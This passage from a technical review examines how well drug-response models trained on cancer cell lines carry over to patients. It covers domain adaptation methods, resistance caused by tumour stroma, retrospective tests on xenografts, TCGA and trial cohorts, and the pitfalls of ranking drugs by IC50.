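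Experiments on colorectal cell lines traced much of the difference to the receptor EGFR. Blocking BRAF lifts the inhibition of EGFR, which then restarts the growth signals by another route. Melanoma cells usually have little EGFR, so they are less able to restart growth this way. Doctors now treat many colorectal cancers that have this mutation with a BRAF inhibitor and an antibody against EGFR.

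For a model that uses only mutations, the relation between input and outcome differs between the two cancers. If the model also receives EGFR activity, much of the problem becomes a shift in the inputs, because colorectal cancers have more EGFR activity and the model can take that into account. Whether the relation shifts therefore depends partly on which inputs the model receives. Colorectal cells also resist the drug in a dish, so a screen with enough colorectal lines contains the information the model needs.

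### Resistance that comes from surrounding tissue

Data from cells grown alone in a dish cannot explain another kind of resistance to BRAF inhibitors. Straussman and colleagues grew 45 cancer cell lines alone or with up to 23 types of stromal cell, the supporting cells found in tissue, and exposed them to 35 drugs. They made the cancer cells fluorescent to track them separately from the stromal cells. Stromal cells weakened the effect of 15 of the 23 targeted drugs (drugs aimed at a specific protein).

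They then tested 18 stromal cell lines with seven BRAF-mutant melanoma lines. Six of the stromal lines, all fibroblasts, protected the melanoma cells from a BRAF inhibitor. The liquid those fibroblasts had grown in also protected the melanoma cells, so the cause had to be a substance the fibroblasts released. The team measured 567 such substances and found that hepatocyte growth factor (HGF) best matched the pattern of protection. HGF activates a receptor called MET, which turns the blocked growth signals back on.

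Adding pure HGF made the melanoma cells resistant, and blocking HGF or MET removed the protection the fibroblasts gave. This showed that HGF caused the resistance. In 23 of 34 melanoma patients, biopsies taken just before treatment had HGF in the stromal cells, and those patients responded significantly less well than the others.

Later work has supported this finding. *MAPK pathway inhibition induces MET and GAB1 levels* reports that in mice with human melanomas, resistance required HGF in the tumour itself, and HGF released into the blood by the liver did not protect the tumours. A blood test might therefore miss this source of resistance. In lung cancers with an EGFR mutation, some fibroblasts from patients' tumours release HGF and weaken the effect of EGFR-targeted drugs, according to *Emerging Insights into Targeted Therapy-Tolerant Persister Cells in Cancer*.

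This kind of resistance is temporary. *Hepatocyte Growth Factor, a Key Tumor-Promoting Factor in the Tumor Microenvironment* explains that cancer cells regain their sensitivity once they are away from the surrounding tissue. An ordinary screen would therefore classify them as sensitive, however many cell lines it included.

Cell lines were still essential to the discovery, because the team could add one type of neighbouring cell at a time and see what changed. Straussman and colleagues also found that two of their seven BRAF-mutant colorectal and brain cancer lines made their own HGF. A model could in principle learn from such lines that HGF predicts resistance, but it would have very few examples.

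### Batch correction followed by regression

Domain adaptation methods adjust a model trained on one kind of data so that it works on another. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of a hospital that buys a new MRI scanner. Its images look slightly different, and an adaptive program could adjust to them without radiologists labelling thousands of new scans.

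Geeleher and colleagues applied a simple version of this idea to drug response:

1. They took gene-activity data and IC50 values from GDSC, which at the time covered 138 drugs and almost 700 cell lines.
2. They gathered gene-activity data from biopsies that trial doctors had taken before treatment, and kept the roughly 10,000 genes that both datasets measured.
3. They used a program called ComBat to make the two datasets comparable.
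4. They removed the fifth of genes whose activity varied least.
5. For each drug, they fitted a ridge regression on all the remaining genes to predict cell lines' IC50 values.
6. They applied the resulting gene weights to the patients' adjusted data to get a predicted sensitivity for each patient.

The team used no patients' treatment outcomes in training. Few cell lines had responded to erlotinib, which blocks EGFR, within the tested doses, so for that drug the team changed the last steps and trained a yes-or-no model on the 15 most sensitive and 55 most resistant lines. They reported that predictions tracked outcomes in three of the four trials.

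ComBat shifts and rescales each gene's activity so that its average and spread match across datasets. Suppose a gene's activity averages 8 in cell lines, with a standard deviation of 2, and 5 in biopsies, with a standard deviation of 1. A biopsy with an activity of 6 is one standard deviation above the biopsy average, so it becomes 10 on the cell-line scale. This works well when the datasets differ because of how activity was measured.

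The same calculation also removes real biological differences. If the tumours in a trial really had less activity of the drug-pump gene ABCB1 than the cell lines, ComBat would raise their values to the cell-line average, and the model would predict too much resistance. One cannot tell from the averages whether a difference comes from a machine or from the tumours. Butler and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with an imagined sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there are different. The right remedy is to calibrate the monitors, since reweighting the patients does not help.

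Researchers still use this approach widely. A January 2026 paper, *Lymph Node Metastasis-Associated Spatiotemporal Mapping of the TFF3-Linked Niche in Breast Cancer*, used pRRophetic, a software package based on it. *CancerOmicsStudio (CoS)*, from May 2026, presents a web server that fits ridge regressions to cell lines and applies them to patients' tumours. For colon cancer, the server predicted the lowest average IC50 values for five drugs, including docetaxel, bortezomib and romidepsin. Those three are potent against many kinds of cell line, so the list may largely reflect general potency, and it is not evidence that the drugs would help patients with colon cancer.

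### Matching whole distributions

ComBat adjusts one gene at a time, so it can miss differences in how genes vary together. Other methods use a neural network to compress each profile into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, and train it to make the representations of cell lines and tumours overlap. A common measure of the gap is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity between two cell lines) + (average similarity between two tumours) − 2 × (average similarity between a cell line and a tumour)

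If the average similarity is 0.6 between two cell lines, 0.6 between two tumours, and 0.2 between a cell line and a tumour, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the two groups overlap perfectly, all three averages are equal and MMD² is 0. The network learns by minimising the sum of its prediction error on cell lines and the MMD multiplied by a chosen weight. A low weight leaves the groups apart, while a high one may erase information that the predictions need. *Generalize Drug Response Prediction by Latent Independent Projection* (Song, Bai and Liu, 2025) describes the model scDEAL, which uses MMD to transfer drug responses from cell lines to single cells.

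### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the fixed formula with a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to classify representations as coming from cell lines or tumours. The first network, the encoder, learns to produce representations that the discriminator cannot distinguish by source, while keeping the information needed to predict the cell lines' responses.

Gradient reversal lets both networks train at once. Normally, after each batch of examples, a network adjusts its settings in the direction that reduces the error. A gradient reversal layer flips this direction for the encoder only, and only for the discriminator's error. The discriminator therefore gets better at telling the groups apart while the encoder makes this harder.

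Song and colleagues' panCancerDR uses this technique without any patient data. Its discriminator tries to identify the type of cancer a cell line came from, and its encoder learns to hide it. The hope is that features that predict response in every type of cancer will also predict it in patients. But all the training lines grew in a dish, so the training doesn't teach the encoder to ignore the effects of growing there. Hiding the type of cancer can also remove useful information. For example, EGFR activity helps to explain why BRAF inhibitors work differently in melanoma and colorectal cancer, but it is also a clue to the type of cancer, so the encoder may learn to hide it.

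### Autoencoders and CODE-AE

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Training it doesn't require drug-response data, so it can learn from the many tumour profiles that have none. CODE-AE uses an autoencoder to separate what cell lines and tumours have in common from what is specific to each.

The encoder splits each profile into a shared representation and a private one, and the decoder uses both to reconstruct the profile. Training makes the shared representations of cell lines and tumours more similar, for instance by using a discriminator. A classifier then learns to predict the cell lines' drug responses from the shared representation alone. For a new patient, the model computes the tumour's shared representation and passes it to the classifier.

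This should help when the private part holds nuisances such as effects of the measuring technique. But ordinary cell lines also lack the HGF that comes from a tumour's fibroblasts, so the method may treat that signal as private and discard it. Without data on patients' responses, training cannot identify which private signals affect response to treatment.

*Multi-task deep latent spaces for cancer survival and drug sensitivity prediction* describes MODAE, a later model that also splits profiles into shared and private parts. It trains the shared part to predict both patients' survival and cell lines' drug sensitivity. However, features that predict survival may not predict whether a patient will benefit from a particular drug.

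### Pretraining and a few patient labels

The methods described so far use no drug responses from patients or patient-derived samples. Fine-tuning, as in few-shot learning, continues a cell-line model's training on such responses. Because the new data include measured responses, this can correct the model where the relation between a tumour's features and its drug response differs from that in cell lines.

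In *Pre-Training on In Vitro and Fine-Tuning on Patient-Derived Data*, researchers pretrained neural networks on 958 cell lines and 282 drugs from GDSC, then fine-tuned them on other datasets, including fresh leukaemia cells, pancreatic cancer organoids and lung tumours grown in mice. They replaced the output layer each time because the new datasets measured response differently, for example as tumour growth instead of IC50. They aligned the gene-activity data with ComBat, which they fitted without the test samples to avoid leakage.

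Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 new examples often made predictions worse, because the network overfitted. With more than 1,000, the advantage of pretraining over training from scratch mostly became insignificant. Each example pairs one sample with one drug, so 100 examples may come from only a few patients.

Jimenez Cortes and colleagues limit the risk of overfitting by adjusting mainly the part of the network that represents the cancer and keeping the part that represents the drug fixed. They adapt their model with data from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour profiles and clinical records. The data they use cover 714 patients, 32 drugs and 2,485 patient-drug pairs, or about 3.5 drugs per patient. Many of these patients must have received several drugs, and when doctors gave the drugs together, the response can't be credited to any one of them.

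The researchers also introduced a difference between the cell-line and patient data. The cell-line profiles include mutations, but the patient profiles contain only gene activity. The team fills the missing values with zeros, which also mean "not mutated", so the model seems to treat every patient's tumour as having no mutations. Fine-tuning may partly compensate for this, but a patient's BRAF mutation still could not affect the prediction.

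### Why aligning the inputs is not enough

Suppose a laboratory tests a drug on 100 cell lines and doctors give it to 100 patients. In both groups, half of the cancers have high MET activity and half have low activity. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that HGF could produce:

| MET activity | Cell lines that respond | Patients who respond |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
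| Low | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

The cell lines and the patients have identical inputs and the same 60% response rate, and differ only in how the inputs relate to response. The best rule for the cell lines predicts a response when MET activity is high. It is right for 70 of the 100 lines but only 30 of the patients. Its AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.29, so it ranks patients worse than chance.

Batch correction, MMD and adversarial training would change nothing here, because the cell lines' and patients' profiles are already identical. These methods receive the cell lines' profiles and responses, but only the patients' profiles. The data they receive would be the same whether or not high MET activity predicted a good response in patients as it does in cell lines, so they would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one.

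Alignment can damage a rule that works. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example that translates easily to drug response. Suppose a measurement is spread evenly between −1 and 0 in cell lines, and those above −0.5 respond. In patients it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 respond. The rule "respond if the value is between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for everyone. Alignment could add 1 to the cell lines' values and subtract 1 from the patients', so that both groups lie between 0 and 1. Cell lines would then respond above 0.5 and patients below it. Any rule based on the aligned value that is right for one group is wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%, and making the model more accurate on cell lines makes it less accurate on patients.

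A well-known bound from the theory of domain adaptation shows what goes wrong:

error on patients ≤ error on cell lines + distance between the two groups' inputs + λ

Here λ is the lowest combined error that any single rule the model can learn would have on both groups. Alignment methods reduce the first two terms, but measuring λ requires patients' responses, and in the example alignment raised it from 0 to 1. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes another case, in which aligning the inputs limits accuracy to 20%, although ordinary training on the original data would have produced a rule that carries over.

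A difference in outcome rates alone can cause the same problem. Suppose 35% of cell lines respond to a drug but only 10% of patients do. If a model is perfect on the cell lines and its representations have the same distribution in both groups, it predicts a response for 35% of the patients, so it is wrong for at least 25% of them. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower bound of this kind and calls methods that learn aligned representations "fundamentally flawed" when outcome rates differ.

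Aligning cell-line and tumour profiles can help when they differ mainly because of how they were measured, and when profiles relate to drug response in a similar way in both groups. But *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) concludes that success often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities, so a good fit between the two sets of profiles is no evidence that the predictions will carry over.

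### Data that could reveal a changed relation

One remedy is to measure whatever causes the change. In the melanoma case, the chance that a patient with a given profile responds is

(chance of response without HGF) × (share of patients without HGF) + (chance of response with HGF) × (share with HGF)

Suppose that BRAF-mutant melanomas respond 80% of the time without HGF and 30% of the time with it. A screen without HGF would show an 80% response rate. If 68% of patients have HGF in their tumours, as in Straussman and colleagues' biopsies, the response rate across all patients would be 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.68, or 46%, even though the cancer cells are the same. A model that takes HGF as an input could learn both response rates. The difference between the screen and patients would then be a change in the model's inputs rather than in how those inputs relate to response.

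To learn the effects of HGF, a model would need training data in which HGF varies. Geeleher and colleagues suggested screening cell lines under simulated stromal conditions, and the experiments with fibroblasts show that this is feasible on a moderate scale. It would cost more than an ordinary screen because each additional type of neighbouring cell multiplies the number of wells. To use the model, a hospital would also have to measure HGF in the patient's tumour.

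Patients' responses are the more direct evidence. In the invented example, patients with high MET activity have an 80% response rate if the cell-line relation holds in patients and a 40% rate if it has reversed. If one treated 20 such patients and accepted the cell-line relation when at least 13 responded, the conclusion would be right about 97% of the time in either case.

Real models use thousands of genes whose relation to response might differ between cell lines and patients, and 20 patients are too few to test them all. Straussman and colleagues could learn something from only 34 patients because their laboratory experiments had already narrowed the question to a single protein.

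## Results when cell-line models are tested on patients' data

Researchers can test a drug-response model without running a trial by applying it to molecular profiles of tumours from patients already treated, then comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes. In these retrospective tests, models trained on cell lines usually predict response better than chance for some drugs but not for others. Most of the tests are small, and most can't show whether a model identified the patients who benefit from a particular drug or just those who would do well on any treatment.

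### Xenografts and patients' cultured cells

Xenografts, which are patients' tumours grown in mice, are the closest thing to patients that laboratories can treat in large numbers. The main public collection, the PDX Encyclopedia from the drug company Novartis, covers about 400 xenografts. Its researchers implanted pieces of each tumour in several mice, gave the mice different drugs and measured changes in tumour volume. The mice absorb and clear drugs, as patients do, but they lack a working immune system.

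Kurilov, Haibe-Kains and Brors (2020), in *Assessment of modelling strategies for drug response prediction in cell lines*, trained models on the gCSI screen and applied them to four groups of xenografts. For 25 lung tumours treated with erlotinib, the predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the tumours' final volume. The models failed for gemcitabine in 32 pancreatic tumours and for paclitaxel in 38 breast and 23 lung tumours. Training only on cell lines from the matching tissue didn't help.

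With 25 xenografts, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.75. Kurilov and colleagues suggest that the predictions worked for erlotinib because it has a single target, EGFR, whereas gemcitabine and paclitaxel disrupt DNA synthesis and cell division, which involve many genes. If so, the models do best on single-target drugs, for which doctors need them least. For example, oncologists already test lung cancers for EGFR mutations before prescribing erlotinib, and the team did not compare its model with that test.

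A model trained on the xenografts' molecular profiles identified the tissue of origin correctly 89% of the time, so the molecular data were not the obstacle. Predicting drug response from the same profiles was much harder. In lung tumours treated with paclitaxel, a model trained on other xenografts reached a squared correlation of 0.46, but each test used only about seven tumours, and random predictions would give 0.17 on average.

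In *Predicting gene essentiality and drug response from perturbation screens*, Bodinier, Dissez and colleagues (2025) tested their model, LEAP, which averages 25 simple regressions for each drug. They trained it on more than 1,200 cell lines and tested it on 227 xenograft-drug pairs, covering 140 xenografts and five drugs. LEAP outperformed every other model, including tree ensembles and neural networks that pool all drugs, although it did worse on xenografts than on cell lines. On unseen cell lines, its average per-drug correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.335 for the next-best model.

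In the same experiment, Bodinier and colleagues tested the few-shot network that Ideker's group had helped to develop. Giving it the measured responses of ten xenografts did not improve its predictions, although the original paper had reported a gain. This casts doubt on one of the optimists' main results but isn't decisive, because the two teams measured gene activity with different techniques and divided the data differently.

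Training directly on xenografts gives an idea of how much better a model could do without cell lines. Gupta, Mohani and colleagues (2025), in *A pan-cancer, pan-treatment model for predicting drug responses from patient-derived xenografts*, used 186 xenografts and 19 treatments from the Novartis collection. Their model's AUROC ranged from 0.60 for lung cancer to 0.70 for colorectal cancer. These scores may be too high because the same tumour could appear in both the training and test sets. Each xenograft received about ten treatments, and the team spread the xenograft-treatment pairs across the two sets by cancer type and treatment. Since even a model trained on xenografts scored this low, cell lines can't fully explain the weak results of cell-line models on xenografts. A few hundred tumours are also too few for a model to learn much from.

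Tests on cells grown from patients' tumours have given mixed results. Sinha and colleagues tried PERCEPTION on cultures from five head and neck cancers and eight drugs. They could not build a usable model for these drugs from PRISM data, so they trained on GDSC instead and reached an AUROC of 0.75. That score leaves out the middle third of responses, which are the hardest to classify, and five tumours are too few to show much about how well a model ranks patients. Bernett and colleagues tested models on cells from 569 leukaemia patients, and the scores were well below those on other cell-line screens.

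### Patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic assessment of deep learning methods for drug response prediction*, made one of the first broad comparisons of neural networks on patients, using tumour profiles and treatment records from TCGA. They trained six published networks on GDSC and applied them to 16 drugs, each with more than ten patients in TCGA. They excluded patients with recorded responses to several drugs. For each network and drug, they tested whether responders had lower predicted IC50 values than non-responders.

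For nine of the 16 drugs, at least one network separated the two groups at the 5% significance level. The number fell to seven with a stricter batch correction, which adjusts the patients' data to match the cell lines' without changing the training data. For the remaining drugs, newer transfer-learning methods did no better.

Luck could account for much of this. The team ran one of the networks in four versions, making nine models in total. If all nine were useless and their errors were independent, each drug would have a 37% chance of at least one "significant" result, and about six of the 16 drugs would pass. The models share training data, so their errors overlap and the number expected by chance would be lower, but the nine drugs that passed are still not far above it.

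The evidence is stronger for CRDNN, a plain network trained separately for each drug on gene activity. It separated responders from non-responders for cisplatin, doxorubicin, etoposide, gemcitabine and vinorelbine. A model with no predictive ability would do so for about one drug in 16. CRDNN's developers had already reported that it beat older methods in several groups of patients, so Shen and colleagues' result partly confirms their findings independently. CRDNN was also the only network to reach significance in a separate group of 169 patients with relapsed multiple myeloma who received bortezomib. The p-value was 0.047, but the test checked for a difference in only one direction. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.09.

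For more than half of the drugs, DrugCell's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank non-responders above responders. DrugCell uses only mutations to describe the cancer, and the TCGA patients had fewer recorded mutations than the cell lines. Shen and colleagues suspect that different methods of identifying mutations caused this difference.

Networks trained on the patients themselves, for eight drugs with more than 80 patients each, predicted response to temozolomide, paclitaxel and docetaxel better than cell-line models did, with an average AUROC above 0.8 for temozolomide. Both kinds of model predicted response to cisplatin and etoposide well, and response to fluorouracil and gemcitabine poorly. Cell lines therefore offered no clear advantage when a moderate amount of patient data was available.

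### Why TCGA's response labels are weak evidence

TCGA set out to catalogue the molecular features of tumours, not to compare drugs, and this limits what its treatment records can show.

Many patients received drugs in combination. If their tumour shrinks, a dataset that lists each drug separately labels the tumour as sensitive to all of them. A failed treatment is more informative, since it suggests that none of the drugs worked well. Removing patients on combinations, as Shen and colleagues tried to do, makes the labels more reliable but leaves fewer patients.

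Doctors also chose the treatments, mostly according to the type and stage of the cancer. Cisplatin, for example, is a standard drug for both testicular cancer, which doctors often cure, and lung cancer, which they seldom do once it has spread. Suppose that 100 patients on cisplatin had these results:

| Cancer | Patients | Responders | Non-responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testicular | 50 | 45 | 5 |
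| Lung | 50 | 15 | 35 |

A model that gave every testicular cancer the same high score and every lung cancer the same low score would have an AUROC of 0.81. It would not help decide which lung cancer patients should get cisplatin, because within each cancer type it would do no better than guessing. Since models predict tissue type far more easily than drug response, a high AUROC pooled across cancer types could easily be mistaken for skill at predicting response. The fair comparison is with a predictor that uses only the drug and the cancer type.

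Scores based on few patients vary widely by chance. With ten responders and ten non-responders, a model with no predictive ability scores above 0.7 about once in 15 tries. If it is tested on 16 drugs with that many patients each, it has roughly a two-in-three chance of scoring above 0.7 on at least one. TCGA's records cover dozens of drugs, so a team that reports only a few can unintentionally present results that were due to chance.

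Most TCGA tumours came from surgery, so some patients had no visible cancer left when drug treatment began. Their doctors could record a complete response whether or not the drug did anything. A high response rate also inflates the area under the precision–recall curve, a score many papers report, which is higher when a model ranks responders above non-responders. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of responders, so if 75% of patients respond, a useless model scores about 0.75. The score therefore means little unless the paper also gives the response rate.

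### panCancerDR

Song and colleagues tested panCancerDR on four drugs in TCGA: fluorouracil, gemcitabine, temozolomide and cisplatin. They chose these because relatively many patients had taken them. The model beat all ten other methods on three of the drugs. On cisplatin, it did slightly worse than two of the methods, including a version of CODE-AE.

panCancerDR trains only on cell lines, but patient data influenced the choice of its input genes. The team selected 3,000 genes whose activity differed significantly between groups of patients, then kept those that GDSC also measured. The paper doesn't identify the groups. If they were responders and non-responders, the test patients' outcomes helped to choose the model's inputs, which is the same kind of data leakage as choosing genes before splitting the cell lines. That leakage could explain why panCancerDR did comparatively well on fluorouracil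 and gemcitabine, which were hard to predict even for the networks that Shen and colleagues trained on patients. If the groups were something else, such as cancer types, the problem would be much smaller.

### How much a few patients' results help

In March 2026, Jimenez Cortes and colleagues published a test of how many patients' results a cell-line model needs before it becomes useful. They trained their model, STaR-DR, on combined data from CTRP and GDSC, which contained 28,833 cell line-drug pairs labelled "sensitive" or "resistant" and covered 690 drugs but only 373 cell lines. They compared it with only one other model, a network of the same design that learned to compress the data and predict drug response in one step instead of in separate stages.

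In the cell-line tests, the two models did equally well on random pairs, unseen cell lines and CCLE, and equally badly on unseen drugs. They differed only when the researchers tested them on patients' data. The researchers conclude that a better score on cell lines alone "should not be interpreted as evidence of improved clinical transferability".

The patient data covered the 714 TCGA patients and 32 drugs described in the previous section. Before training on any patients' results, both models predicted poorly. The team then trained them further on increasing numbers of patient-drug pairs with known responses. Both improved, but STaR-DR improved faster. It was clearly ahead with only 20 pairs and stayed ahead at every larger number. The paper gives the scores only as a graph, averaged over five runs.

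The paper does not say whether the patients used for this extra training were separate from those used for testing. The average patient appears in about 3.5 pairs, so a random split would put some patients on both sides. This overlap can't explain the lead at 20 pairs, because the other pairs from those 20 or so patients would make up only about 2% of the test data. With 500 training pairs, though, roughly four in ten test pairs would involve a patient who was also in the training data, so any scores near that size would be less reliable.

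A larger doubt is that the team pooled all 32 drugs and every type of cancer when scoring, so a model could improve by learning which drugs or cancers tend to go with a good response in TCGA, without getting better at matching patients to drugs. The paper doesn't include a predictor that uses only the average response for each drug and cancer type, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this.

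The choice of comparison model also limits the conclusions. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues argue that a matched network isolates the effect of training in stages, which is reasonable for the question they asked. But both networks learned from the same cell-line responses, so comparing them can't show whether those responses helped. Testing that would require a third model trained only on the same 20 pairs. It is also unclear why training in stages would help so much. The researchers credit pretraining on "large collections of unlabeled molecular profiles", but the profiles came from the same CTRP and GDSC data and included no tumours.

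The researchers also measured how far patients' tumours lie from the training cell lines in a simplified map of the molecular profiles. The distance was about 30 times that between the training cell lines and CCLE, though some of it may come from the zeros used in place of the patients' missing mutation data.

### Patients from finished trials

Clinical trials have better records than TCGA because doctors give a planned treatment and measure its effect on a schedule. Even so, Geeleher and colleagues reported only three small successes in four trials in 2014, which was modest support for the software later based on their method.

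Sinha and colleagues developed PERCEPTION, which predicts drug response from measurements of single cells. They tried to build models for 133 approved drugs and kept the 44 whose predictions had a correlation above 0.3 with measured responses in cell lines not used in training. They then tested PERCEPTION on three groups of trial patients.

The largest group was 28 patients with multiple myeloma, treated with a combination of four drugs. The team had usable models for only two of the four drugs, carfilzomib and lenalidomide. It tried five rules for turning predictions about groups of cells into one forecast per patient. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 depending on the rule, and the published figure is the highest of the five. Because the smaller outcome group had only seven patients, even a rule with no predictive value would typically score about 0.13 above or below 0.5, and choosing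 the best of several rules makes a high score by chance more likely.

Sinha and colleagues then fixed the rule and applied it to 14 patients with breast cancer who had taken ribociclib, a drug that stops cells from dividing, together with the hormone treatment letrozole. This is the fairest of the three tests, because the patients' data were not used to choose the rule. Seven of the patients had responded, and PERCEPTION's AUROC was 0.78. The p-value was 0.049 on a one-sided test, or about 0.1 on a two-sided one. The ribociclib model's correlation on cell lines was 0.26, below the team's cutoff of 0.3.

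When the team trained the model only on breast cancer cell lines, the AUROC in these patients fell to 0.52. Training on all cancer types gave the model far more examples, and the better result fits the general finding that the number of cell lines limits these models. The trial also had a third group of patients, who took letrozole alone. Applying the ribociclib model to them could show whether it predicts the effect of ribociclib or just which tumours shrink more easily.

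In lung cancer, PERCEPTION reached an AUROC of 0.88 on a different task. The biopsies came from 24 patients, and the score measures how well the model distinguished those taken after treatment had begun in patients whose cancer was progressing from those of patients whose cancer was under control. The model therefore detected resistance that had already developed rather than predicting it. This could help doctors decide when to change drugs, but it is little evidence on whether the model can help them choose the first one.

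PERCEPTION had an average AUROC of 0.83 across the three patient groups, compared with 0.67 for Beyondcell, the best published alternative, and about 0.5 for a version of PERCEPTION trained on shuffled responses. The average includes the myeloma patients whose data the researchers used to help choose the rule. Sinha and colleagues call for more retrospective tests before prospective studies of the method.

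### A test with patients on other drugs

In both Geeleher's trials and the groups used to test PERCEPTION, the researchers scored only patients who had received the drug in question. Rydzewski, Peterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting cancer drug TARGETS* that such a test can't tell a predictive marker from a prognostic one, which may just reflect how aggressive the tumour is.

TARGETS is a set of elastic net models, one for each of 449 drugs in GDSC, fitted using the activity and mutations of 702 genes that earlier research had linked to cancer. After fitting the models, the developers froze them so that no later dataset could influence them.

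Two preliminary checks gave the models limited support. The predictions correlated with measured responses in CCLE for all 18 drugs that the two screens share, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.65, but the screens also share many cell lines, so this was not a fully independent test. In 9,430 TCGA patients, the predictions mostly agreed with approved biomarkers. For example, the models rated lung cancers with an EGFR mutation as more sensitive to erlotinib. This check did not use TCGA's response labels, which are poor. It shows that cell lines reproduce some well-established links between mutations and drugs, but doctors can already test for those mutations directly.

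The main test involved 100 men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to hormone-lowering treatment. After a biopsy, some received enzalutamide or abiraterone, which block the hormone signals that drive the cancer, and others received different drugs. GDSC included neither enzalutamide nor abiraterone, so the researchers used their model for bicalutamide, an older drug that blocks the same signals. They counted a patient as responding if his PSA, a blood protein doctors use to monitor prostate cancer, fell by more than half.

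Men who responded to enzalutamide or abiraterone had been rated more sensitive than those who did not (p = 0.038). Among men on other drugs, the ratings did not differ significantly between responders and non-responders (p = 0.21). Those two results alone would not show that the model is specific to the drug, because one p-value can fall just below 0.05 and another above it by chance. The team therefore also fitted a formula of this kind:

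log-odds of response = a + b × score + c × treatment + d × (score × treatment)

Here "treatment" is 1 for men on enzalutamide or abiraterone and 0 for the others. If the score measured only the men's general outlook, it would have the same relation to outcome in both groups, and d would be zero. The estimate of d differed from zero (p = 0.025).

This is the best evidence among these studies that a model trained only on cell lines can identify patients who benefit from a particular kind of drug. The team fixed the model in advance and tested it on the right question. However, the evidence comes from 100 men and is based on a laboratory marker, PSA, rather than survival. Doctors also chose the treatments, and they may have avoided enzalutamide and abiraterone in men whose cancer had already resisted such drugs. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways that affect how PSA responds.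 A stronger test would apply the same model, unchanged, to stored biopsies from a trial that randomly assigned men to one of these drugs or to chemotherapy.

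## From a predicted response to a treatment choice

Even if a model correctly predicted the IC50 of every drug for a patient's cancer, an oncologist could not just pick the drug with the lowest value, because the drug has to kill the cancer at a dose the patient can tolerate. The oncologist would also need to know how the patient would fare on the other options and, since real models make mistakes, whether using one would lead to better choices than using none.

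### Why the lowest IC50 does not identify the best drug

Ranking drugs by IC50 can put the worse candidate first, because IC50 doesn't account for the blood level patients can tolerate. In a hypothetical example, drug A has an IC50 of 0.1 micromolar, but its side effects keep its blood level below 0.02 micromolar. Drug B has an IC50 of 1 micromolar, and patients tolerate a blood level of 5 micromolar. Drug A ranks first, but drug B is the better candidate because its blood level can reach five times its IC50, while drug A's stays below a fifth of its IC50.

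Ovchinnikova, Born and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming limitations in current measures of drug response*, analysed a laboratory screen of 26 drugs on 43 pancreatic cancer organoids. Ranked by dose-response area, bortezomib was the most effective drug for almost every organoid, and disulfuram came second in almost 80% of them. Bortezomib treats blood cancers, and disulfuram treats alcohol dependence. The team explains that some drugs rank highly for any sample because they are potent or toxic whatever the cells.

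One earlier proposal is to divide the IC50 by the highest dose that doctors give. The result is 5 for drug A and 0.2 for drug B, so drug B, the better drug, now ranks first. But when Ovchinnikova and colleagues applied the ratio to GDSC, the drugs still ranked in much the same order for every cell line. Some of that similarity may be real, since a drug that works better than another on most cancers should usually rank above it. The ratio also doesn't include any measurement of healthy cells. Another method, drug sensitivity scoring, adds the responses of control cells, which are more directly relevant to toxicity.

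### Scoring each drug against its own average

Ovchinnikova and colleagues propose comparing each response with the usual response to the same drug:

z = (this cancer's response − average response to the drug) / (standard deviation of responses to the drug)

A z-score of −2 means that the cancer is two standard deviations more sensitive to the drug than the average cancer. In the organoids, bortezomib no longer dominated the rankings, and the top drug varied between organoids.

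The z-score removes the easy part of the prediction, but the hard part remains difficult. The team trained four many-drug models on GDSC, including DeepCDR and a simpler one that looks up similar examples, and then replaced all the molecular data with zeros. The models predicted IC50 values as well as before, so they had been relying on information about the drugs alone. The same models largely failed to predict z-scores, with or without the molecular data. They also failed on the organoids after training on cell lines.

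A separate linear regression for each drug, trained and tested on the organoids, did far better. Its average correlation peaked at about 0.93 with roughly 350 selected genes. That looks too high for 43 organoids, given that GDSC1 and GDSC2 agree at only about 0.75. If the team chose the genes using all 43 organoids before splitting them into training and test sets, data leakage could explain the score. A test on organoids from another laboratory would show whether the regressions predict that well on new samples.

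A ranking by z-score can also mislead a doctor. Suppose drug C leaves 95% of cancer cells alive on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and leaves 91% alive in one patient. Its z-score is −2. Drug D leaves 40% alive both on average and in this patient, so its z-score is 0. Drug C ranks first, although about nine in ten of the patient's cancer cells survive it. The z-score measures how unusual the patient's response is, but a doctor also needs to know how well the drug works in general and what side effects it causes.

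### Prognostic and predictive markers in a two-by-two table

Even a correct forecast that a patient will do well on a drug leaves open whether another drug would have done as much. Suppose two trials, in different cancers, each randomly assign patients to drug A or drug B. Researchers measure marker 1 in the first trial and marker 2 in the second, and in each trial half of the patients have a high value. The invented response rates are:

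| | Marker 1 high | Marker 1 low | Marker 2 high | Marker 2 low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Drug B | 45% | 15% | 40% | 50% |
| Advantage of drug A | +15 points | +15 points | +20 points | −20 points |

Marker 1 is prognostic because patients with a high value do better on either drug, but drug A is the right choice for everyone. Marker 2 is predictive because the better drug depends on its value. Giving each patient the drug that marker 2 favours would yield a response rate of 55% in the second trial, compared with 45% when everyone gets the same drug.

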